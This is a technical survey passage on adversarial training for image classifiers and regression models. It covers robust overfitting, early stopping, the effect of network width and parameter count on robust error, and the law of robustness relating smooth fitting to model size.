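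Robust overfitting does not require a sudden drop in the learning rate. Smoother schedules gave smoother curves with the same late rise, though none reached as low a minimum. The size of the attack matters more. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows severe robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets but only mild overfitting at 2/255.

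Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens because a larger attack budget makes hard examples dominate training. In logistic regression, the size of an example's update is roughly proportional to one minus the predicted probability of its label. If an attack lowers every score by 1, this quantity rises from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy example with a score of 4, but from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard one with a score of 1. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, robust training accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images barely changed after the learning rate dropped, so nearly all the additional fitting was on harder images.

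Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem, which affects fast methods that train against a single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes how robustness to multi-step attacks falls to almost zero partway through training, while the network still resists the single-step attack. A stronger attack reveals this failure on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images.

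### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the most robust checkpoint instead of the last one. With this change alone, Rice and colleagues reduced the robust error of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to 42.3%. TRADES, then regarded as a substantial improvement, had reported 43.4% with the same architecture and type of twenty-step attack.

TRADES had itself benefited from early stopping, because its public code ended training one pass after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Much of the apparent progress since the original method thus came from comparing networks whose training was stopped early with one whose training was not. Prolonged training therefore probably accounts for part of the baseline network's 54-point robust generalisation gap.

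Choosing the checkpoint by its test error would understate the error, so Rice and colleagues also chose one using 1,000 held-out training images. For a smaller network, the checkpoint chosen this way had a robust error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% of the checkpoint with the lowest test error.

No other single remedy did better than early stopping by the end of training. The final robust error was 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 55.2% with a penalty on the squared weights. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With the 500,000 web images of Carmon and colleagues, the best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, but the error fluctuated so much late in training that the final networks averaged 47.1%.

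Early stopping is now used by default, usually with other regularisation. Wang and colleagues also average the network's weights over recent updates and use label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the labelled class to the others. Lee and colleagues propose smoothing the labels of hard examples more than those of easy ones.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) found that the problem persists with Muon, a newer optimiser, with large losses of robustness late in several training runs. It recommends choosing checkpoints by robust accuracy on held-out data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. It reports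 that robust overfitting disappears when the attacker maximises the margin of misclassification rather than the loss that the network minimises.

### Why an exact fit is fragile without noise

The classical reason to avoid fitting the training data exactly is that the model also fits the noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) showed that an exact fit can harm robustness even when the data are noiseless.

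Their first model is linear regression with targets y = x·θ*, where θ* has length 1. The inputs are standard Gaussian and have more dimensions than there are examples. Ridge regression minimises the mean squared training error plus a penalty λ‖θ‖². As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent also converges to when it starts from zero. A positive λ has much the same effect as stopping gradient descent early.

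The attacker may move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, but only at right angles to θ*, so every perturbation is consistent. Now split the estimate into a part along θ* and a part across it. Let A be the distance between the part along θ* and θ* itself, and let B be the length of the part across. On an unaltered input the prediction error e is Gaussian with variance A² + B². The attacker can shift the prediction by εB in either direction and always chooses the one that enlarges the error. The worst loss is (|e| + εB)², and its average is

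$$\text{robust error}=A^2+(1+\varepsilon^2)\,B^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;B\sqrt{A^2+B^2}.$$

The first term measures the part of the true signal that the estimate misses, which the attacker cannot exploit. The second term weights the part of the estimate orthogonal to θ* by 1 + ε², because that part causes errors on unaltered inputs and also lets the attacker move the prediction. The third term arises because the attacker's shift adds to the existing error. When ε = 0, only the standard error A² + B² remains.

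Even without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator has a component orthogonal to θ*, because it recovers only the part of θ* that lies in the span of the training inputs. With few examples, the angle between the interpolator and θ* is large. A ridge penalty shrinks the whole estimate, which increases A and reduces B.

Without noise, standard error is lowest at λ = 0, so a very small penalty hardly changes it, but it reduces B in direct proportion to λ. So for any ε above zero, some positive penalty gives a lower robust error than the exact fit. The table uses the formula of Donhauser and colleagues with four times as many dimensions as examples and a budget of 0.4. The formula is exact only in the limit of large n and d, but it closely matched their simulations with 1,000 examples.

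| Fit | A² | B² | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit, λ → 0 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.655 | 0.112 | 0.766 | 0.971 |
| Ridge, λ = 3.5 | 0.766 | 0.051 | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| Always predict zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under attack, the exact fit is worse than always predicting zero. A penalty of 3.5 is close to the best choice, but it raises standard error by 9%. An exact fit would need about 30% more examples to match that penalty's robust error, and those examples would also lower its standard error to about 0.67. In this model, regularisation can therefore replace additional data for reducing robust error, but not for reducing standard error.

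The theorem applies to estimators trained without perturbations, not to adversarial training. Donhauser and colleagues left adversarial training out of the regression analysis for two reasons. Training on consistent perturbations would reveal the direction of θ* and so recover the true function. The usual ℓ2 attack, which can also move inputs along θ*, prevents an exact fit and acts much like a ridge penalty.

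### Adversarial training in logistic regression

In classification, a model can fit attacked examples exactly, because it only has to get the sign of each score right. Donhauser and colleagues therefore used adversarial training in their second model, logistic regression with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The data consist of 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions, and the true label is the sign of the first coordinate.

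With a small enough ridge penalty, the classifier classified every training example correctly under attack. Reducing the penalty well below that level raised both robust and standard error. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect. Unlike in the regression model, regularisation here improves both standard and robust accuracy.

Overfitting remained when Donhauser and colleagues allowed only consistent perturbations, which don't change the true label, and the robust error was similar. They ran this test because an ordinary ℓ∞ attack can push the first coordinate across zero in about 8% of the training examples, which then have the wrong label, and this noise could have caused the overfitting. They also derived the errors in the limit where n and d grow in proportion, which confirmed the benefit of a penalty.

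The proposed explanation, supported by simulations but not proved, is that an exact fit spreads its weights over too many coordinates. An attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.1 can shift the score of an evenly spread classifier of length 1 by about 8.9, although its typical score is only about 1. A classifier that relies on a few coordinates is much safer. Without a penalty, training eventually maximises the smallest margin over all the examples. Some examples have a first coordinate close to zero, so the true classifier has a very small margin on them. To increase that margin, the learner has to use coordinates that carry no information about the label. A strong penalty makes the average margin matter more, and the true classifier does well on that average.

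Mislabelling some of the training examples gave surprising support for this view. The robust error of the unpenalised classifier fell once there were enough wrong labels to make an exact fit under attack impossible. The best ridge penalty still did better, so Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend wrong labels as a remedy. But the experiment is good evidence that the harm comes from requiring an exact fit when many different fits are available. It is less certain how far this applies to deep networks. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other recent explanations of robust overfitting, based on training dynamics, stability and the complexity of the functions the network must represent.

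### When adversarial training increases robust error

Overfitting late in training reduces the benefit of adversarial training, but the method normally still gives a lower robust error than standard training. The directed attacks that Clarysse and colleagues studied are an exception. In their linear model, the attacker can change only the coordinate that identifies the class, which is r/2 or −r/2. If there are fewer than d − 1 examples, the robust error of the maximum-margin classifier is

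$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})\,(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sigma M}\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the other coordinates and M is the margin with which those coordinates alone separate the training examples. When examples are few, M is close to σ√(d/n). The two budgets must be below r/2. Every increase in the training budget makes the fraction smaller and the robust error larger, so standard training, with a training budget of zero, is the best choice.

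With the same settings as before (r = 12, σ = 1 and d = 10,000) and a test budget of 4.5, the formula gives these approximate robust errors:

| Examples | Standard training | Adversarial training with a budget of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 44% |
| 500 | 2% | 30% |

Because adversarial training makes the classifier rely more on noise, its predictions become less sensitive to the attack but are wrong much more often on unaltered inputs. The loss of clean accuracy is the larger effect, so robust error increases here.

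Clarysse and colleagues observed the same thing with pretrained networks that distinguished water birds from land birds. The attacks darkened or brightened the bird, or added motion blur. With 20 training images, adversarial training slightly reduced the share of predictions that an attack changed, but raised standard error by more. Under the lighting attack, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training when there were fewer than about 200 training images, and a lower one when there were more.

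Early stopping did not remove the harm in these experiments, so regularisation cannot always substitute for more data. Clarysse and colleagues also report in the published version that adversarial training improved robustness to ordinary ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks even with few examples, so the harm does not extend to the usual CIFAR-10 measurements.

### Stopping early and adding images

Wang and colleagues provide a direct comparison between early stopping and more data. They trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes of 50,000 images, with different numbers of generated images, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack:

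| Generated images | Pass with the most robust checkpoint | Robust accuracy at that checkpoint | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |

With 500,000 images, robust overfitting disappeared and stopping training early made no difference. The network's accuracy on its training images also fell as their number grew, so it no longer fitted them all exactly. Having more images may also delay overfitting because each one appears less often. But with 20 million images, robust accuracy did not decline late in training, even after 2,400 passes.

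Early stopping raises robust accuracy by 9.1 points over the final network trained without generated images, while training with 500,000 generated images raises it by 17.5. Early stopping therefore achieves about half the gain without new images. Its effect on clean accuracy is about 2 points, compared with 8 from the generated images.

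## Random features and wide networks: when more parameters raise robust error

Early stopping keeps a large network from fitting its training data exactly. A smaller network might do the same because it is less flexible. Linear models are a poor way to test this because they have one parameter per input coordinate, so adding a parameter also adds a coordinate. That changes the prediction problem and gives the attacker another direction in which to perturb the input.

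In linear models, overparameterisation need not reduce clean accuracy. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derived exact errors for noisy linear regression with Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 attack. Adversarial training gave a lower standard error than ordinary training when there were more parameters than examples, and a higher one only when there were many examples per parameter. Training against an ℓ2 attack acts much like a ridge penalty, which stabilises a noisy fit but also shrinks a correct one. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST.

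Javanmard and colleagues also found double descent under adversarial training. In double descent, error peaks when a model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows. Their model's error was lowest before the peak. But linear regression tends to do best with few parameters even without an attacker, so this is weak evidence about how size affects robustness.

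### A random first layer

Hassani and Javanmard avoided both problems by studying random features. The target is y = x·β plus noise, where x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates and β has length 1. The model is a two-layer network,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\theta_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Each $w_j$ is a fixed random unit vector. The function σ replaces negative values with zero and then subtracts a constant so that every feature averages zero. Training adjusts only the p second-layer weights $\theta_j$. We can therefore increase p without changing the inputs, the true function or the attacker's options.

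Random features models also behave more like large neural networks than linear regression does. In the setting Hassani and Javanmard plotted, ordinary training gives the lowest error when p is unlimited, so any rise in robust error with p in that setting must come from the attack.

The network learns by exact adversarial training, with squared error and an ℓ2 budget of ε. The theory describes the limit in which n, d and p all grow in proportion. The robust error then depends only on the noise, the budget, and the ratios p/n and n/d.

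### Reducing training to five numbers

The proof first simplifies the attack. A perturbation of fixed length barely changes the input to any one hidden unit, because its effect spreads over a very large number of random directions. Few units switch between zero and non-zero output, so the network is practically linear around each input. The attacker can shift the prediction by ε times the local slope s, which is nearly the same for almost all inputs. If M² is the mean squared error on unaltered inputs, noise included, then

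$$\text{robust error}=M^2+\varepsilon^2 s^2+\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon M s.$$

More parameters can therefore lower M and still raise the robust error if they make the function steeper.

Gaussian equivalence then replaces each feature with ½$w_j\cdot x$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance about 0.09. The noise takes the place of the nonlinear part of σ, which is uncorrelated with the linear part. Hassani and Javanmard prove that this substitution leaves the limiting robust error unchanged, so they can analyse a linear model with noisy features instead of a network.

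The last step uses the convex Gaussian min–max theorem. Adversarial training chooses weights to minimise the loss under attacks that maximise it, and the problem involves a large random matrix of training data. The theorem compares this problem with a much simpler one that has two random vectors instead of the matrix and nearly the same solution. As the dimensions grow, the randomness averages out, leaving a min–max problem over five numbers that a computer can solve quickly.

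*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) applies exact analysis to the training process itself, following stochastic gradient descent step by step as it uses each example once. For least squares without label noise, a suitable constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the optimum in standard training, but no constant rate does so in adversarial training. The paper does not vary the number of parameters separately from the input dimension.

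### Robust error as the network grows

Hassani and Javanmard plotted the theoretical error curves for d = 100, n = 300 and noise variance 0.5, and also trained networks of this size by gradient descent. The simulated errors closely matched the curves, although 100 dimensions is far from the infinite-dimensional limit.

With ε close to zero, the curve shows ordinary double descent. Error peaks at p = n, where the network has just enough parameters to fit all the training data, and then falls as p increases. As ε grows, the peak moves to larger p, so a network needs more parameters before its error starts to fall again.

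When networks are adversarially trained on 300 examples with budgets of 1 or more, those with very few parameters have the lowest robust error. They predict roughly zero for every input, which gives a robust error of 1.5, the variance of the target. Adding parameters raises robust error to a peak and then lowers it, but it stays above 1.5 however large the network becomes.

Small budgets give a milder result. At the same noise level and a budget of 0.05 or less, robust error is lowest at a finite network size with more parameters than examples, and rises slowly as the network grows further. Without noise, the same happens for budgets up to 0.5.

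The best ratio of parameters to examples (p/n) is smaller for larger training sets. In one set of curves, at a budget of 0.1 and with 100 or 1,000 examples per input dimension, robust error rises over the whole plotted range of p/n. But a network with a low p/n is not necessarily small for the task. With 100 examples per dimension, a network with a tenth as many parameters as examples still has ten parameters for each input coordinate.

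These curves show robust error only. They do not establish that a larger network loses more clean accuracy under adversarial training.

### An attack as large as the signal

The most striking result, that training does worse than predicting zero, depends on a very strong attack. The true function varies only along the direction β, where the input has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with ε = 1 can therefore change the true target by as much as the signal normally varies, while the loss is still computed against the original target. The perturbation looks modest only in comparison with the whole input, which has a typical length of 10 when d = 100.

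The formula for robust error shows what this does to predictors that need no training. Javanmard and colleagues proved it for linear functions, for which s is the length of the weight vector. They also showed that the linear predictor with the lowest robust error is always a shrunken copy of the true function. At noise variance 0.5, the robust errors are:

| Budget ε | Always predicting zero | True function | Best multiple of the true function |
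|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.63 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 6.76 | 1.50 |

At ε = 1, the true function does far worse than predicting zero, and the best linear predictor improves on zero by less than 0.1%. Random features cannot beat that linear predictor at any width, because their nonlinear part only adds to M and s. With this much noise, nothing the network could learn would have been noticeably more robust than zero, so the curves at ε of 1 or more are weak evidence about the effect of overparameterisation.

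The noiseless case is more informative because adversarial training failed to find a better predictor that was available. At ε = 1, the true function multiplied by one half has a robust error of 0.90, compared with 1.00 for predicting zero. A wide network could come close to this scaled function, yet the trained networks' robust error stayed above 1.00 at every size.

The table also shows a tradeoff that more data cannot remove. At ε = 0.5, the most robust linear predictor is about 0.64 times the true function, and its error on unaltered inputs is 0.63, compared with 0.50 for the true function. The tradeoff exists because the attacker is allowed to change the true target. If the attacker could use only consistent perturbations, which leave the target unchanged, the true function would have an error of 0.50 at every budget.

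### Consistent attacks on models with more features

Vilucchio and colleagues distinguish attacks that preserve the true score from attacks that change it. They study linear classifiers on inputs z whose true label is the sign of the score w*·z. A consistent perturbation preserves this score, so it must be orthogonal to w*. A trained classifier is vulnerable to such a perturbation only through the part of its weight vector that is also orthogonal to w*.

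For Gaussian inputs and ℓ2 attacks, a consistent attack with budget ε causes the same error as an unrestricted attack with budget ρε, where ρ is the sine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. If the cosine of that angle is 0.8, then ρ = 0.6, and restricting the attacker to consistent perturbations is equivalent to cutting the budget by 40%. If the weights are perfectly aligned, then ρ = 0 and consistent attacks have no effect, though unrestricted attacks still do.

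To study overparameterisation, Vilucchio and colleagues assume that the label depends on d hidden variables, while the learner sees p noisy features of them. The attacker changes the hidden variables. With the strength of the attack in training and the ridge penalty tuned for each setting, adding features had opposite effects on two measures:

- The usual robust error, which allows every perturbation within the budget, stayed about the same or rose slightly.
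- The consistent robust error, which allows only consistent perturbations, fell. It fell faster when there were more training examples.

The second measure counts both inputs the model misclassifies without any attack and inputs it misclassifies only after a consistent perturbation. The share of inputs in the latter group rose slightly as features were added, so the overall fall came from better accuracy on unaltered inputs. In this model, then, more parameters improve clean accuracy but make correct answers slightly more fragile. The overparameterisation explanation requires the opposite effect on clean accuracy, because it has to account for a decline.

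More training examples reduced every error measure. The curves for different numbers of features cross, so no single degree of overparameterisation is best for all training set sizes.

Vilucchio and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary training on a two-layer network with 256 hidden units and between 1,000 and 16,000 input features, and found the same trends. Their attack used 50 steps and five random restarts, and they projected each step to keep the perturbation consistent. The hidden layer stayed the same size, so the experiment shows the effect of adding input features, not of widening the network. For adversarially trained linear classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, the consistent robust error rose or fell with overparameterisation depending on the number of examples.

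A newer version of the paper adds a proposition that both consistent trends reverse when p/n becomes extremely large. Its formulas imply that the classifier's correlation with the true rule shrinks to zero, which would reduce clean accuracy to 50%. That limit does not fit the model, in which the added features contain only faint noise. With a strong ridge penalty, for example, the trained classifier approaches the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and for n = d the clean error of that average tends to about 29% as p grows. The predicted reversal is therefore doubtful, and the trends in the simulated range are more reliable.

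### Network size under standard training

Experiments on image networks mostly find that larger networks are more robust, but many don't use adversarial training. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) used standard training on 26 small convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had between about 10,000 and a million parameters, so the smallest had fewer parameters than training images and the largest had many more. Borji trained each network five times and tested it against a single-step attack and 20-step projected gradient descent.

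Accuracy rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off. The main measure averaged clean and robust accuracy, so part of the trend reflects only better clean accuracy. When Borji divided each network's scores by its clean accuracy, the trend weakened but did not disappear. Some large networks were less robust than smaller ones.

The study did not check whether the attacks had failed, which matters because network size can affect how well an attack works. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but gained no real robustness, since Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's optimisation-based attack still succeeded against them. The paper attributes this to larger networks having smaller gradients, which give gradient-based attacks a weaker signal to follow.

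Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, tested whether failed attacks explain the contradictory results in this literature. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on MNIST and a residual network on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths with the depth unchanged. They trained each model for 1,000 passes and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

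They then attacked 1,000 test images with projected gradient descent at a range of budgets. They used a diagnostic tool to check for six known signs that such an attack has failed and found none. AutoAttack, which includes a method that needs no gradients, gave the same ranking of networks. In every case the larger networks were more robust, even where extra width had stopped improving clean accuracy.

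Gupta and colleagues also estimated each network's Lipschitz constant, which is its maximum steepness. They measured the largest slope at slightly noisy versions of the test images, which gives a lower bound. For the fully connected and residual networks, this lower bound fell as robustness rose. An upper bound calculated from the weights was too loose to show any trend.

This is good evidence that a failed attack does not explain the advantage of large networks under standard training. It does not cover adversarial training, which Gupta and colleagues excluded. They summarise related work on adversarially trained networks as suggesting that overparameterisation reduces robustness, but the experimental results are more mixed.

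### Width under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network for CIFAR-10 with a version whose layers were ten times wider. They trained both on unaltered images, on images altered by a single-step attack, and on images altered by projected gradient descent. Robust accuracy in the table is for projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy, narrow | Clean accuracy, wide | Robust accuracy, narrow | Robust accuracy, wide |
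|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7% | 95.2% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Single-step attack | 87.4% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Under standard training, the wide network is very slightly more robust at this budget. Both networks trained on the single-step attack learned to resist only that attack, and stronger attacks fooled them every time.

The last row is the most relevant to the loss of clean accuracy. Compared with standard training at the same width, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one. Adding parameters while keeping the same 50,000 training images removed about two fifths of the loss. Mądry and colleagues explain that a network with too little capacity can gain robustness only by losing performance on natural images.

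However, the narrow network could not fit the attacked training images well, while the wide one fitted them almost perfectly. The comparison therefore shows that having too few parameters is harmful, but it doesn't test the effect of adding parameters to a network that already fits those images. Wang and colleagues' comparison of network sizes has a similar limit, because those networks were trained on a million generated images.

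In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found a drawback of width in adversarially trained networks. They trained 34-layer wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and varied only the width. They measured clean accuracy, robust accuracy and perturbation stability, which is the share of test images for which no permitted change alters the prediction, correct or not.

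As width increased, clean accuracy improved and stability steadily declined. Robust accuracy, which depends on both, was slightly higher at five times the basic width than at ten. Wu and colleagues also attribute robust overfitting mainly to falling stability, which is consistent with the slight improvement in standard error that Rice and colleagues saw late in training.

They explain the decline through the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope within the budget around an input. They argue that this constant grows with width in the neural tangent kernel regime, where networks are so wide that training hardly moves any single weight. For the same regime, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually reduces robustness. Gupta and colleagues measured smaller slopes in larger networks after standard training,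 so slopes can evidently rise or fall with size.

The lower robust accuracy at the greatest width came partly from the training settings. Wu and colleagues had kept the TRADES penalty weight at 6, the value from the original paper, for every width. With the same penalty weight, a wider network favours clean accuracy more. Raising the penalty weight made wide networks more robust, so Wu and colleagues recommend increasing it with width instead of copying a value tuned on a small network.

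## The law of robustness: why smooth fitting takes many parameters

Wide networks can be less stable under attack, but Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as fitting them at all, where d is the input dimension. A smooth function here is one with a small Lipschitz constant L, so an ℓ2 attack with budget ε changes its output by at most Lε.

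### The theorem

The setting is regression with n examples, inputs scaled to a length of about 1, and labels between −1 and 1 that contain some noise. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input, and no predictor can have a mean squared error below σ² on new data. A model whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − γ, for some positive γ, has therefore learned part of the noise in its training labels.

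The law of robustness is that, with high probability, every model with p parameters that does this has

$$L\ \ge\ C\,\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where C is a constant and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. With about as many parameters as examples, which can be enough for an exact fit, L is at least of order √d. To keep L constant, p must be of order nd.

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average on nearly all inputs:

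$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\ \le\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right),$$

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Gaussian inputs have this property with c = 1, and so do inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, with other constants. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

### Why few smooth functions fit the noise

The argument is simplest when the labels are fair coin flips, +1 or −1, and the model must fit them exactly. If a function f is chosen before seeing the data and its average is zero or below, it must exceed its average by at least 1 to output +1. With d = 1,000, c = 1 and L = 5, isoperimetry limits the probability of this on a given example to about four in a billion. About 100 of 200 training examples have the label +1, and the probability that f outputs +1 on all of them is at most about 10⁻⁸³⁸. In general, the probability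 of fitting n examples is of order exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

A learner can choose among many functions after seeing the data. If the parameters are bounded, rounding each one to a fine grid barely changes the function, so p parameters give only about eᵖ different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Adding up each function's probability of fitting the data shows that at least one is likely to fit only if p is at least of order nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

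For other noisy labels, Bubeck and Sellke show that a model's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise. Isoperimetry again makes such a correlation unlikely for any fixed smooth function.

The rate is essentially the best possible. In high dimensions, random inputs lie far apart, so a sum of smooth bumps, one at each training input, can fit every label. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) parameters. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first reduces the number of parameters but makes the function steeper, at the rate in the formula.

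The law also applies to a pruned large network, with p replaced by the number of non-zero parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. It can fail when parameters are unbounded, as Bubeck and Sellke showed with a three-layer network in which a single very large parameter selects a function from a very long list.

Two-layer networks do not allow this trick, at least with common activations. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law for them, up to one logarithmic factor, for piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. Each hidden unit bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has no bend larger than 2L, however large the weights are, and this limits the number of distinct functions. For a network with m hidden units fitted to n examples, L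 is at least of order √(n/m), so a smooth fit needs about one hidden unit per example.

### Parameter counts for image datasets

Multiplying the number of images by the number of pixel values gives very large parameter counts. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be much lower, because images probably occupy a small part of pixel space. They consider effective dimensions of 15 to 150 for MNIST and about a hundredth of the number of pixel values for ImageNet. They give no figure for CIFAR-10, so the table uses the MNIST range.

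| Dataset | Images | Pixel values | Parameters at full dimension | Parameters at effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million | 0.9–9 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | 0.75–7.5 million |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 200,000 | 2.8 trillion | about 28 billion |

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law's figure for MNIST with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. They call the comparison highly speculative but consider the law far more accurate than the old rule of one parameter per example. The evidence for this is thin, because 200,000 parameters is closer to the number of images than to the law's lower figure of 900,000.

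For ImageNet, they suggest that robust models might not exist yet because the networks of 2021 were too small, with 100 million to a billion parameters. The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. One estimate they cite is about 40, which would require only 560 million parameters, within the range of those networks. Their calculation also assumes 14 million images, while the version of ImageNet commonly used to test robust networks has just over a million.

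The CIFAR-10 baseline network, WRN-28-10, has 36 million parameters, which is less than a quarter of the requirement at full dimension but several times the requirement at the effective dimensions in the table. The shortfall at full dimension only roughly doubles the lower bound on L, because of the square root.

A Lipschitz constant near 1 is also stricter than is needed to resist the usual attack. Colour values in CIFAR-10 typically differ from their mean by about a quarter of the full scale, so changing every value by 8/255 moves an image about an eighth of its typical distance from the average image. If a network outputs +1 or −1 on the unaltered image, this attack cannot reverse the sign if L is below 8 in these units. By the law's scaling, L = 8 takes 1/64 as many parameters as L = 1, or about 2.4 million at full dimension.

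All these counts ignore the constants, which are unfavourable. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with explicit, unoptimised constants. At CIFAR-10's size, with c = 1 and completely random labels, its lower bound on L exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. The law therefore describes how the required size grows with n and d, but it cannot establish that a particular network is too small.

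### Data without isoperimetry

Nobody knows whether real images satisfy isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped this assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their lower bound on L is of order √(n/p), without the factor √d, so the number of parameters might only have to grow in proportion to n. They consider this consistent with the fact that models with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

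They also prove a lower bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size. Examples in a bounded region must get closer together as their number grows, and a function has to be steep to fit different noise at neighbouring inputs. More data can therefore make it impossible to fit the noise smoothly, though in high dimensions this happens extremely slowly. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004 at full dimension and about 2 at an effective dimension of 15.

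Peter keeps the factor √d under an assumption that is weaker than isoperimetry and lets smooth functions deviate from their averages more often. This result holds only when p is at most about 16n, so for images it does not show that a smooth fit needs on the order of nd parameters. Peter also extends the original law to models with several outputs, to examples that depend on one another, and to mixtures whose components have different isoperimetry constants.

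### Average distance to the decision boundary

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness because doubling all of a network's scores doubles the constant without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

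They consider classifiers whose training error is clearly below the lowest test error achievable in their class, which again means fitting noise. Under isoperimetry and mild regularity conditions, the average distance to the boundary is then at most of order √(p/(nd)). With inputs of length 1 and p = n, this bound is 1/√d, the typical size of a single coordinate. p must be of order nd for the distance to be comparable with the length of the input. Without the regularity conditions, the bound is p/(n√d), so order n√d parameters might be enough.

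This theorem applies to finite sets of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. For networks with continuous parameters, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law for the average score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the average distance to the decision boundary.

They tested the prediction on fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, and on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of the training images correctly, then estimated the distance to the boundary by increasing the size of an attack until the network's prediction changed. The average distance grew with width and then levelled off, much like test accuracy. The size of the weights did not follow test accuracy in this way.

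These results agree with the law but do not test whether smooth fitting takes on the order of nd parameters. An attack that misses the nearest decision boundary overestimates the distance to it. The average distance can also rise while a small perturbation still changes the classification of many inputs. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the experiments did not use adversarial training.

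### From smoothness to robust test error

The law relates training error to smoothness, not to robust error on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the three a "fantastic open problem", and *Does Order Matter* derives one connection. If a model's mean squared training error is R, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε can raise it to at most (√R + Lε)². On new data, the robust loss cannot be below σ². The robust generalisation gap is therefore at least

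$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

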